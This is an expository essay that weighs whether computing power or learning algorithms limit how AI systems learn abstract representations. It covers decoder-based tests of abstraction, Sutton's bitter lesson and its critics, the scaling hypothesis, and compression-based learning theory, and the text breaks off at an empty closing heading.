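# Compute or algorithms: what limits the learning of abstract representations in AI

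## What counts as an abstract representation, and what it means for compute or algorithms to limit it

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers choose a mathematical structure with a very large number of settings, supply data, and run a procedure that changes the settings until the outputs improve. Such a system is useful on a new problem only to the extent that it has learned something the new problem shares with the old ones. An abstract representation is an internal code for such a shared property. Some researchers expect present methods to produce more of these representations given more computing power, while others think better methods are needed first.

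Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is on the second side. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, reprints his remark that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who takes the somewhat different position that the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". How far such researchers disagree depends on what they mean by "abstract", "algorithm" and "limit".

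### How a network learns

Nearly all of today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units loosely inspired by neurons. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, transforms the sum and passes the result on. The strength of a connection between two units is called a weight. When the network receives a photograph, each unit takes a value, and the pattern of values across a layer is that layer's representation of the photograph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers pick out edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training produces these features without anyone writing them in by hand.

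Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, split a learning system into four parts: an architecture (how the units connect), a dataset, an objective that scores the outputs, and a learning rule. The score is the loss, and lower is better. The usual learning rule is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the full list of weights after t steps, L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L points in the direction the loss rises fastest. The rule repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and η sets the size of the step. The learning algorithm consists of the architecture, objective and update rule. The data are separate, though many writers include them in the algorithm.

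Developers train large models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they run a huge and varied body of text, images or sound through the network. For a language model, the objective is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In post-training, they adapt the pretrained model with smaller, chosen sets of examples, or by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common convention, which the experiment *Pretraining progress is mostly data* follows, estimates pretraining compute as 6 × N × D, where N is roughly the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety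 Report 2026*, the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, about 800,000 times as much.

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ways of using it: drawing several answers and picking one, reasoning for longer, searching through partial solutions, and checking the work. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a laboratory can also use this computation in its training programme, so training compute and test-time compute are less separate than their definitions suggest.

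Loss falls predictably as training compute increases. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this trend, usually a power law such as L ≈ A × C^(−b), where L is loss, C is training compute, and A and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b were 0.05, halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Simon and colleagues describe such laws as holding within a family of architectures, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows why they hold or what determines the exponent. A steady fall in loss doesn't show whether a network's internal representations are becoming more abstract, because average error on text that resembles the training text can fall simply because the network has stored more particular facts.

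Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these settings rather than another, and it can come from small details. Simon and colleagues review work in which researchers rescaled a network's output. Scaling it down favoured "rich" learning, in which the hidden features reorganise around structure in the data, and scaling it up favoured "lazy" learning, in which they hardly change.

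A learner with a good bias is sample efficient, meaning it needs few examples to reach a given level. The Transformer article reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a Florida driving licence. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles of road, and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates human sample efficiency, since a learner driver already has years of experience of seeing and moving about.

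### The decoder test

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020), a neuroscience paper, gives one of the sharper definitions of "abstract". It uses a decoder, a simple program that reads the activity of a set of units (in this paper, mostly brain cells) and guesses some variable, such as the colour of the thing in view. The decoders are linear, which means they put a flat boundary through the space of activity patterns, with one answer on each side. A decoder is usually trained on some trials of every condition and tested on other trials of the same conditions. This paper instead leaves whole conditions out of training and tests the decoder on those. A variable is in an abstract format if the decoder does significantly better on the left-out conditions than it would if the conditions sat at random places in the space. The score,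 averaged over all the ways of choosing which conditions to leave out, is called cross-condition generalisation performance.

Take a network with two units and four things to look at, and consider two ways in which it might code them.

| Item | First arrangement | Squares swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

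In the first arrangement, one unit carries colour and the other carries shape. A colour decoder trained only on the two circles will put its boundary halfway between them, at 0.5 on the first unit, with blue on the high side. It then labels both squares correctly, although its training included no squares. After the swap, the same decoder labels the red square blue and the blue square red, even though all four items are as distinct as before and a lookup table could still identify each one.

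The second unit still separates circles from squares, so a decoder trained on all four items can classify shape easily. But if the decoder is trained only on the red items, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), its boundary is the diagonal line halfway between them. Both blue items lie exactly on that line, so the decoder does no better than chance on them. Training on red items therefore doesn't carry over to blue ones, even though shape is easy to read from the representation.

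Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the same shapes and colours and turn the test into a graded score. The abstraction score for colour is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one from the red circle to the blue circle and the other from the red square to the blue square. It is 1 in the first arrangement and −1 after the swap, when the score for shape is 0. They show that, under mild assumptions, a decoder's error on the unseen condition falls as the score rises. When they trained an image network on pictures of simple solid objects, its score levelled off well below 1, so abstraction comes in degrees.

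A system that memorises gives every case its own arbitrary pattern. With enough units, a linear decoder can read almost any variable from these patterns, even on new trials of familiar conditions, but it fails on new conditions. Brains sometimes do something similar. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in monkeys that had to hold or release a button in response to four pictures, under two sets of rules that switched without warning. Just after a picture appeared, a decoder could identify the current rules from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90 per cent of the time, but the cross-condition score for the same variable was at chance.

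Good performance, such as a high benchmark score, does not prove abstraction either. The same researchers trained a small network to look at handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and report whether each was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. A decoder could read every one of them from the last hidden layer with accuracy close to 1, but only the two in the training objective were abstract. The layer therefore held the information needed for 33 other tasks without representing any of them abstractly. Abstraction still seems to matter for behaviour. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the cross-condition score for the rules in force dropped in all three brain areas studied, while ordinary decoding showed no significant change.

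Abstraction also takes learning. In the experiment in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, blue and green signalled two contexts in one set of stimuli, and pink and khaki signalled them in another. Early in training, neurons that responded differently to the two contexts in the first set tended not to do so in the second. By the end, a decoder trained to distinguish the contexts in one set also worked on the other.

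Experimenters have to choose the variable and the conditions before running the test, so it cannot find an abstraction that none of them thought of. Because the test uses a linear decoder, it may also miss a code that is consistent but curved. Passing the test shows only that a later stage of the network could use the code, not that any stage does.

### Features, relations and rules

Colour is a feature, a property of a single item. Much of what people want from AI involves relations and rules, which must meet a stricter standard to count as abstract. A relation, such as "larger than" or "two steps away from", is the same whatever items it holds between. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* reports an example in people. Volunteers saw objects that had positions on two separate graphs, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the distance between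 a position on one graph and a position on the other, regardless of which objects were there.

A rule specifies what follows from what. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* gives the example of a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant, who already knows that the starter comes before the main course and that the bill is for the food, and only has to map this knowledge onto the particulars. Similarly, the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory describes analogy as matching patterns of relations across domains whose surface features differ. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) draws on this theory for a set of tests for video models. The tests include Raven's matrices, which are grids of figures with one missing entry that a solver can fill in only by working out the pattern.

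The decoder test extends fairly directly to relations, since researchers can train the decoder on some pairs of objects and test it on others. The test is harder to apply to rules, because there may be no single variable to decode. Researchers then tend to give the system new problems instead, but a right answer does not show how the system reached it. A network might well encode features cleanly and rules poorly, so the claim that a model has abstractions is close to meaningless unless it specifies which kind.

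### What it takes to be the bottleneck

When a network has ended up with the swapped arrangement, the bottleneck is the factor that, if increased alone, would bring the missing ability soonest. There are four possibilities.

- Compute is the limit if the same method on the same data would reach the first arrangement with a larger network or a longer run.
- The learning algorithm is the limit if the method keeps arriving at the swapped arrangement at any affordable scale, because that arrangement fits the training data equally well, and a different architecture, objective or update rule would tip it the other way.
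- Data are the limit if the training set holds only red circles and blue squares. Colour and shape then always go together, and no amount of computation will reveal which is which. A few blue circles would. (A strong inductive bias might guess right, but it would be guessing.)
- Two factors are complements if neither helps alone. A new architecture might pay off only in large networks, for example, while the old one gains nothing from size.

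Strict complements of that last sort are probably rare. In the milder version, each factor helps by itself and helps more when there is more of the other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute. An improved method that shifts the line sideways saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. One that makes the line steeper saves a larger proportion as scale grows, so the gain can't be cleanly divided between the method and the compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the scaling law alone: because compute has diminishing returns, continued progress depends on using it ever more efficiently.

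Some factors barely interact, though. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested every combination of seven model designs and seven datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The sum of a design effect and a data effect accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, at least for the small models in that experiment.

Because the definition specifies "soonest", the bottleneck depends on how quickly compute grows and new methods arrive. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. If that increase would be enough and no new method is likely to arrive earlier, compute is the bottleneck, even if a better method would have needed far less compute.

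What a system needs in order to learn can be different from what limits the pace of research. Researchers find better learning methods largely by running experiments, which need chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending. So a network might need only a better algorithm that takes little compute to run, while a shortage of compute slows the search for that algorithm. Epoch AI raises a similar possibility about automated research. If the valuable innovations are those that bring gains at scale, even a very large staff of AI researchers may make little progress without bigger training runs. A researcher who blames compute because the lab is short of chips and a colleague who blames algorithms because the models generalise badly could therefore both be right.

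### Three things people call "algorithms"

The word "algorithm" is at least as ambiguous. Sometimes it means knowledge that people write into a program. *Transformer* describes how AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues against algorithms of this kind in his "bitter lesson", which says that general methods that rely on computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking.

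Other people use "algorithm" to mean a general way of learning, such as gradient descent, reinforcement learning or the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. LeCun's proposed Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture is an algorithm in this sense. It would compress its input into a more abstract state that leaves out unnecessary detail, and predict such states rather than raw words or pixels. It contains no hand-coded rules about any subject, so someone can accept everything Sutton holds about hand-coding and still think LeCun is right about learning. People often overlook this combination when they divide the field into believers in scale and believers in algorithms.

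Sometimes "algorithms" also includes better data. Forecasters often divide progress into compute and a remainder, which they label "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that a large fraction of this remainder, over the past three years or so, came from improved datasets. That claim is based on experience in the field, but *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives it some support. It found that between 2019 and 2025, changes in data reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and changes in model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These were small models, and careful selection of data may matter less for large ones, which have capacity to spare.

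Adding some blue circles to the training set may well be enough for an unchanged network to learn a good representation of colour. A forecaster who counts data as part of algorithms would call that algorithmic progress. An opponent of LeCun could cite the same result as evidence that the learning method never needed to change.

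## The historical argument: Sutton's bitter lesson and the replies to it

Sutton's objection to hand-coding is based on history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation were the most effective by a large margin. People on both sides of the debate about scale quote the essay, and it is short enough to examine premise by premise.

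### The argument

The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers can easily ignore this fall over the few years of a typical project, so the obvious way for them to get better results is to build in what they already know about the subject. But in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has computation per dollar doubling every 18 months. At that rate, the same budget buys four times as much computation after three years and about a hundred times as much after ten.

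Sutton's next premise is that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, then stops helping, and eventually holds progress back. Researchers who spend time encoding expertise have less time for methods that scale, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Special-purpose knowledge also complicates a program and makes it harder to speed up or enlarge with extra computation. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but thinks they usually do in practice.

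The last premise is that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. Search examines large numbers of possibilities, such as sequences of moves in a game, and learning adjusts a system using data or experience. If all the premises are right, a method that looks crude today will overtake the carefully engineered one. The lesson is bitter because researchers tend to prefer the engineered method.

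### Chess, Go, speech and vision

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search and special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played. The program used little learning. The match is therefore good evidence that search can beat encoded expertise, but almost no evidence about whether computation produces abstract representations.

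Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had again put enormous effort into avoiding search, and search again proved more effective, this time combined with a value function, an estimate of how well a position will turn out. The Go program learned this function by playing against itself, so it had to discover what good positions have in common. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, Sutton describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier program that learned backgammon, but adds that AlphaGo's designers also changed how the search worked.

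In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states and estimate the probabilities statistically. The statistical systems did more computation and won. Deep learning later continued this trend, using even more computation and even less human knowledge.

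Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced all of these programs. The networks keep only convolution and a few similar assumptions.

In Go, speech and vision, the winning systems used a different learning method as well as more computation. Sutton nearly makes this point himself when he writes that speech recognition needed both massive computation and a means of putting it to good use. But he reports no comparison in which an older learning method got the same computation as its successor, or the successor got less. Without such a comparison, the four cases are strong evidence against hand-coded expertise but only weak evidence that compute matters more than learning algorithms.

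### What counts as a meta-method

Sutton objects to building the contents of minds into AI systems, such as simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He argues that the world is endlessly complex, so developers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture its complexity. On this view, a system should discover its own representation of colour or of "larger than".

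Sutton's essay doesn't settle whether gradient descent on a very large network is already such a meta-method. A believer in scale can say that it is and cite Sutton for the advice to stop tinkering, but LeCun can also cite him when proposing his own architecture as a better meta-method. Sutton's summary in the Sequoia Capital interview explicitly leaves room for new algorithms: "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation."

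That criterion is usable but hard to apply in advance. A new method has to be tried first in a small network, and researchers can't tell from good results there whether its advantage will grow, persist or vanish at a thousand times the size.

### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, made a much stronger claim a year later, after OpenAI released GPT-3. This language model had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without being specifically trained to. Gwern took this as support for what the essay calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The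 essay contrasts this with a weak version, which it attributes to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale.

Gwern also proposed a mechanism by which scale could produce abstraction. A large network contains a vast number of possible sub-models. Those that memorise or rely on superficial features are quick to learn, and training finds only these when the network is small or the run is short. For example, a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums as a lookup table in the space that a general procedure for addition would occupy, but not every sum that appears, openly or implicitly, in a large part of the internet. As examples accumulate, the table has to grow while the procedure stays the same size, so at some point the simplest sub-model that predicts the data well is one that does arithmetic.

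The same reasoning extends to text in general. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5, and at about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains are tiny. Always matching a pronoun to the name before it, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of whether somebody in a story is alive lowers it by far less. People score about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the last few tenths of a bit depend on logic, causality and common sense, so a network that matched people would have had to learn them.

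Sutton's four cases don't establish any of this. Even if scalable methods beat hand-coding, it doesn't follow that researchers already have the methods they need. Gwern's mechanism also depends on data, not just compute, because a lookup table fails only when the examples are too many and too varied to store.

Gwern listed several ways the idea could fail: the necessary text might not exist, networks might keep absorbing facts without ever abstracting from them, or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture. The scaling law was little help in judging whether the idea would fail. Gwern calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute over GPT-3 would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but answered "I don't know" to the question of what a future scaled-up model would learn.

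The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, which takes GPT-3 as its baseline, was more definite. It forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast has failed badly. By September 2025, as Patel pointed out to Sutton, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But their developers had by then added reinforcement learning to pretraining, so the result doesn't vindicate the original strong scaling hypothesis either. Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* describes a later 13,000-word essay in which Gwern offers a theory of why language models lack truly flexible, human-like intelligence and how developers might train models that have it.

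### How much human design went into the winners?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that supposedly general systems contain a great deal of human ingenuity and that Sutton had overlooked where it was applied. His main example is convolution, in which a network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. A cat in the left corner then produces the same pattern as a cat in the right corner, but in a different place. People designed this property into the network, and Brooks wrote that making a network learn it from examples would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

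Convolutional networks are an awkward example for Sutton. He counts them as a success for general methods, but he also lists space and symmetries among the things nobody should build in, and convolution assumes a symmetry of space. That assumption is much broader than a rule for recognising cats, because it holds for X-rays as well as holiday photographs. Sutton's distinction between general methods and built-in knowledge is therefore probably best read as one of degree.

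Defenders of scale answer more directly that large networks can do without convolution. Gwern cites transformer-based image models that match the best alternatives when large enough, and work in which plain, fully connected networks did surprisingly well. The transformer has its own human-designed component, attention, which lets each token draw on the others to a degree that depends on their content. Gwern thinks attention mostly improves efficiency, and that older recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, would probably have worked too with more compute and data.

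If that is correct, good architecture makes abilities possible sooner but is not necessary for them. Architecture could still be the bottleneck, since an older design that needs a hundred times the computation might not reach the same abilities for years.

Brooks's other objections concern the data that networks need. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake that no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks thought that tens of millions of training images had not been enough to teach the network the difficult task of perceiving an object's true colour in changing light. He argued that adding more labelled images would build in human knowledge just as much as designing a stage for colour perception would. GPT-3 weakened this objection a year later, because it learned from raw text without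 labels. It also partly weakened his objection about the number of examples, because it could learn tasks from a handful, though only after training on a large part of the internet.

Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing, with some chip designers reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year towards twenty. Even a doubling every 18 months would explain a factor of only 1.6 in the fivefold yearly growth of training compute. The remaining factor of about three must have come from other sources, such as more chips, more specialised chips and longer training runs. Much of that requires more spending, whereas Sutton's premise was that computation gets cheaper. Brooks was too pessimistic about how much computation would be available, but his advice to count the total cost has held up better.

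The chess program Stockfish is a common example on this side of the argument. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) compares it with Leela, a neural network that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing an enormous number of games. In 2019, Stockfish had a very fast, human-engineered search but still judged each position by human-made criteria, and Leela was stronger. The Stockfish team then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest and put it inside their search. The combination beat Leela, has been the leading chess program since 2020, and runs on a phone.

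Breunig takes this as a rejection of scaling, which is right as far as network size goes. But search is one of the two methods that Sutton recommends, and the team discarded human judgement about positions. The example shows that a small learned model can beat a large one by using more computation during play. This has little bearing on abstraction, since a chess program needn't carry anything over to a different problem.

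### Whether the four cases are typical

Sutton chose fields in which scale had won. Breunig notes that in these fields, unlike many others, success is easy to measure and the task is easy to represent as data. A game of Go has a winner, and a transcript can be checked against the recording. Katherine Bailey made a similar point in a 2019 reply to Sutton, quoted in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*. She argued that the lesson applies where the measure matches the real goal, but that some researchers will be "in the wrong classroom" if the goal is something as vague as "solving intelligence".

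The success of neural networks on language is the best reply to this. Few people thought language had a clean objective, and Sutton told Patel that the success had surprised him because "language seemed different". Next-token prediction turned out to be an easily measured goal, and models trained on it gained many other abilities too. So the pattern has held in at least one field that wasn't on the original list.

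Abstraction is a harder case, because researchers have no agreed score for it and the training loss doesn't measure it. Sutton claims less for his lesson than many of his readers do. He told Patel that it was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70.

### The knowledge in the training data

Rogers (2026) raises a stronger form of Brooks's point about labels in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, which distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need, which Rogers doubts many language researchers seriously believe. Rogers then asks whether language models fit even the soft reading, given that people wrote nearly all the models' training data.

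Rogers argues that games were a misleading place to start. A Go program can generate as many games as it likes, choose which positions to explore, and rely on the result of each game. By contrast, somebody has to write text, developers have to use what exists, and its quality depends on what the writer was trying to achieve. Rogers explains in slides for the same work that model-generated text can teach a format, such as what a summary looks like, but the facts and turns of phrase still have to come from people.

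More damagingly, Rogers reports that developers use "data ablations" to select training text that raises scores on particular benchmarks. In Rogers's view, developers now gather hundreds of examples of each pattern, much as the programmers of older systems wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. Beren Millidge draws the same parallel in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes laboratories spending billions of dollars on doctors and other experts who write questions and model answers, and calls this a large-scale repeat of the expert-systems era.

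A defender of Sutton can reply that he objected to building knowledge into the program, and that the program here is still a general learner, since the same network and update rule will also learn from legal opinions or recipes. This seems the right reading of the essay. It also means that part of the success that appears to come from compute is due to data.

A representation isn't any less abstract just because it comes from human work, since a network that reads a million human-written sums still has to find what they share. The real difficulty is that developers select the examples. If they have supplied examples of every pattern in a benchmark, a high score may reflect that coverage, and the network may have no representation that would carry over to a pattern they left out. Rogers expects this failure in rare cases. Coverage is a less convincing explanation of the Olympiad results, because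 the organisers set new problems every year.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton does not side with the companies that scale up language models. He told Patel that these models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas intelligence requires predicting what will happen. They have no goal in the world, so they can't learn from experience whether an answer was good. Their weights also stop changing once training ends, so they can't learn from later events. He agreed that they use massive amounts of computation, but they also take in massive amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

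Patel mainly objected that developers could do both: train a model on text first, and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is always possible but has always turned out badly in practice, because people become locked into that approach. He admitted that this psychological explanation was speculative. The historical claim rests largely on the same few cases, and imitation does save computation. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, argues that discarding what evolution and culture have already worked out would mean using computation to work it all out again. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel later presented imitation as complementary to reinforcement learning. He expected language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build systems that follow Sutton's design.

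The exchange most relevant to abstraction was about generalisation. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," Sutton said. He argued that it finds a solution to the problems in the training set, but when several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that generalises. He thinks that when models do generalise, it is because researchers fiddled with them until they did. Patel offered the Olympiad as a counterexample. Sutton replied that the only way to solve some of those problems may be to find something that solves all of them, and he declined to call that generalisation.

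But this is very nearly Gwern's account of arithmetic, since both describe data that only a general solution fits. Sutton declines to use the word, but a network that found such a solution would have an abstract representation, however it got there. The dispute is now about data that allow several solutions. Sutton's statement is too sweeping there, because gradient descent does favour some solutions over others, as the work on "rich" and "lazy" learning found. That finding doesn't settle whether it tends to favour the abstract ones, and Sutton is right that nobody designed it to.

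By 2026 Sutton's verdict had softened slightly. In the Sequoia Capital interview he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He considered them a positive example of the bitter lesson because they made enormous scaling possible, but also a negative one because the supply of human text is finite. He called synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulator is tiny compared with the real world. His former student Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are worth having. Javed thinks an agent can learn from simulations if it builds and corrects them itself.

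In July 2026 the two men founded Oak Lab to pursue this. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton, announcing the lab, called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Abstraction is central to the plan. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises the design, in which an agent builds a feature from its experience, sets itself a subtask based on that feature, learns a behaviour that achieves the subtask, learns to predict the behaviour's results, and uses the predictions to plan. The agent then uses the features that prove useful to build more abstract ones. The loop has no fixed end, and according to The Decoder, only computing power limits it.

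The design doesn't work yet. It needs a network that can keep learning without overwriting what it has learned, and Javed calls the lack of one "absolutely an algorithmic gap". The founders' proposed remedies include a separate, learned step size for every weight, and continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units during training. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post. In it, a method with learned step sizes found a real pattern in a noisy stream where standard gradient descent fit the noise, but this result is a long way from an agent that forms its own concepts.

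Oak Lab's stated goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that with present technology the memory alone would probably draw more than that. Sutton expects hardware to improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the goal is plausible only if the agent could run on 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already run it on less.

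## What learning theory says about when abstractions can be learned

Theorists have studied an idealised version of the case that Gwern and Sutton describe, in which only a general solution fits the data, and there more computing power helps. They have also proved results for cases where several solutions fit the same data, and there it helps much less.

### Prediction and compression

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next bit of any sequence. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the definition. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and consider every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, x. Give each program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and add up the weights:

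M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Every program that fits x contributes to this prediction, but each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated 500 times. A program that prints 01 forever might be 50 bits long. One that stores all 1,000 bits would be at least 950 bits longer, so its weight is smaller by a factor of at least 2^950. A program that prints the pattern 500 times and then switches to printing only 1s needs about nine more bits to store the number 500, which cuts its weight to roughly one five-hundredth. The method therefore assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing. It averages over many programs rather than picking the shortest, but *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that compressing the data almost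 always gives optimal predictions too.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the method's errors. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the total squared difference between its predictions and the true probabilities has a bound that depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the true distribution (its Kolmogorov complexity). *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) relates the bound to k ln 2, where k is that length in bits. If k is 1,000, the expected squared errors add up to about 700 at most, however long the sequence is, so their average over a million predictions is below 0.001.

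*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that any predictor, including a language model, can serve as a compressor, and any compressor as a predictor. If a model gives a token probability p, an encoder can store that token in −log2 p bits, so a token with a one-in-eight chance takes three bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that the average of this length is exactly the loss that developers minimise in training. The argument for compute is that more compute lowers the loss, a lower loss means a shorter encoding, and the shortest encodings of rich data come from programs that capture its regularities. Training a model to predict would therefore push it to learn abstractions.

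This pressure can produce abilities that the source of the data never used. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the culprit's name when the book reveals it, a model has to work out who did it, although the novelist may have just picked someone at the start. The paper tested the idea on sequences of eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. A transformer was shown part of the table of probabilities, with the rest hidden. It learned to read the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence itself, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. Its loss matched the theoretical value for doing both.

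### From the ideal learner to a trained network

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can detect all of them. Computable methods can only approximate it, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues that language models do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that good prediction is compatible with Solomonoff induction but isn't evidence for it, since any sufficiently general predictor exploits visible statistical patterns. It seems right that a low loss can't prove a model approximates Solomonoff induction, but this doesn't show that networks fail to find short programs.

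The training loss also leaves out the length of the model's weights, which anyone decoding the compressed text would need. Strictly, that length should count too, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* acknowledges. A billion weights at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes. Ordinary training penalizes this length little or not at all, which is part of why a lower loss may reflect only stored facts. Gradient descent also does not search through all programs, and there is no general guarantee that it will reach the shortest one the network could hold.

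Limited computation changes which program is best, sometimes in favor of a longer one. Finzi and colleagues studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a simple rule updates repeatedly. The rule produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The shortest program for predicting a distant future state applies the rule once for every step. A learner that can't run that many steps does better to learn the types of glider and what happens when they collide.

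The researchers measured how many bits of structure a network had extracted from the data. When networks predicted the final state directly, they extracted more structure as compute increased. Past a certain amount of compute, networks that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured structure dropped abruptly, apparently because brute-force calculation had replaced the concepts. The researchers consider this unusual and expect more compute to bring out more structure in natural data. Still, the shortest program is not always the most useful abstraction.

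The same researchers ran a chess experiment in which the effect of the data's format depended on compute. One network read each game as the moves followed by the final board. Another read the board first, so it had to infer how the pieces had got there. The board-first network ended with a higher loss but did better when the researchers retrained it to judge which side had the better position. At small compute budgets, the networks learned about the same amount of structure from either format.

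### Why every learner needs a bias

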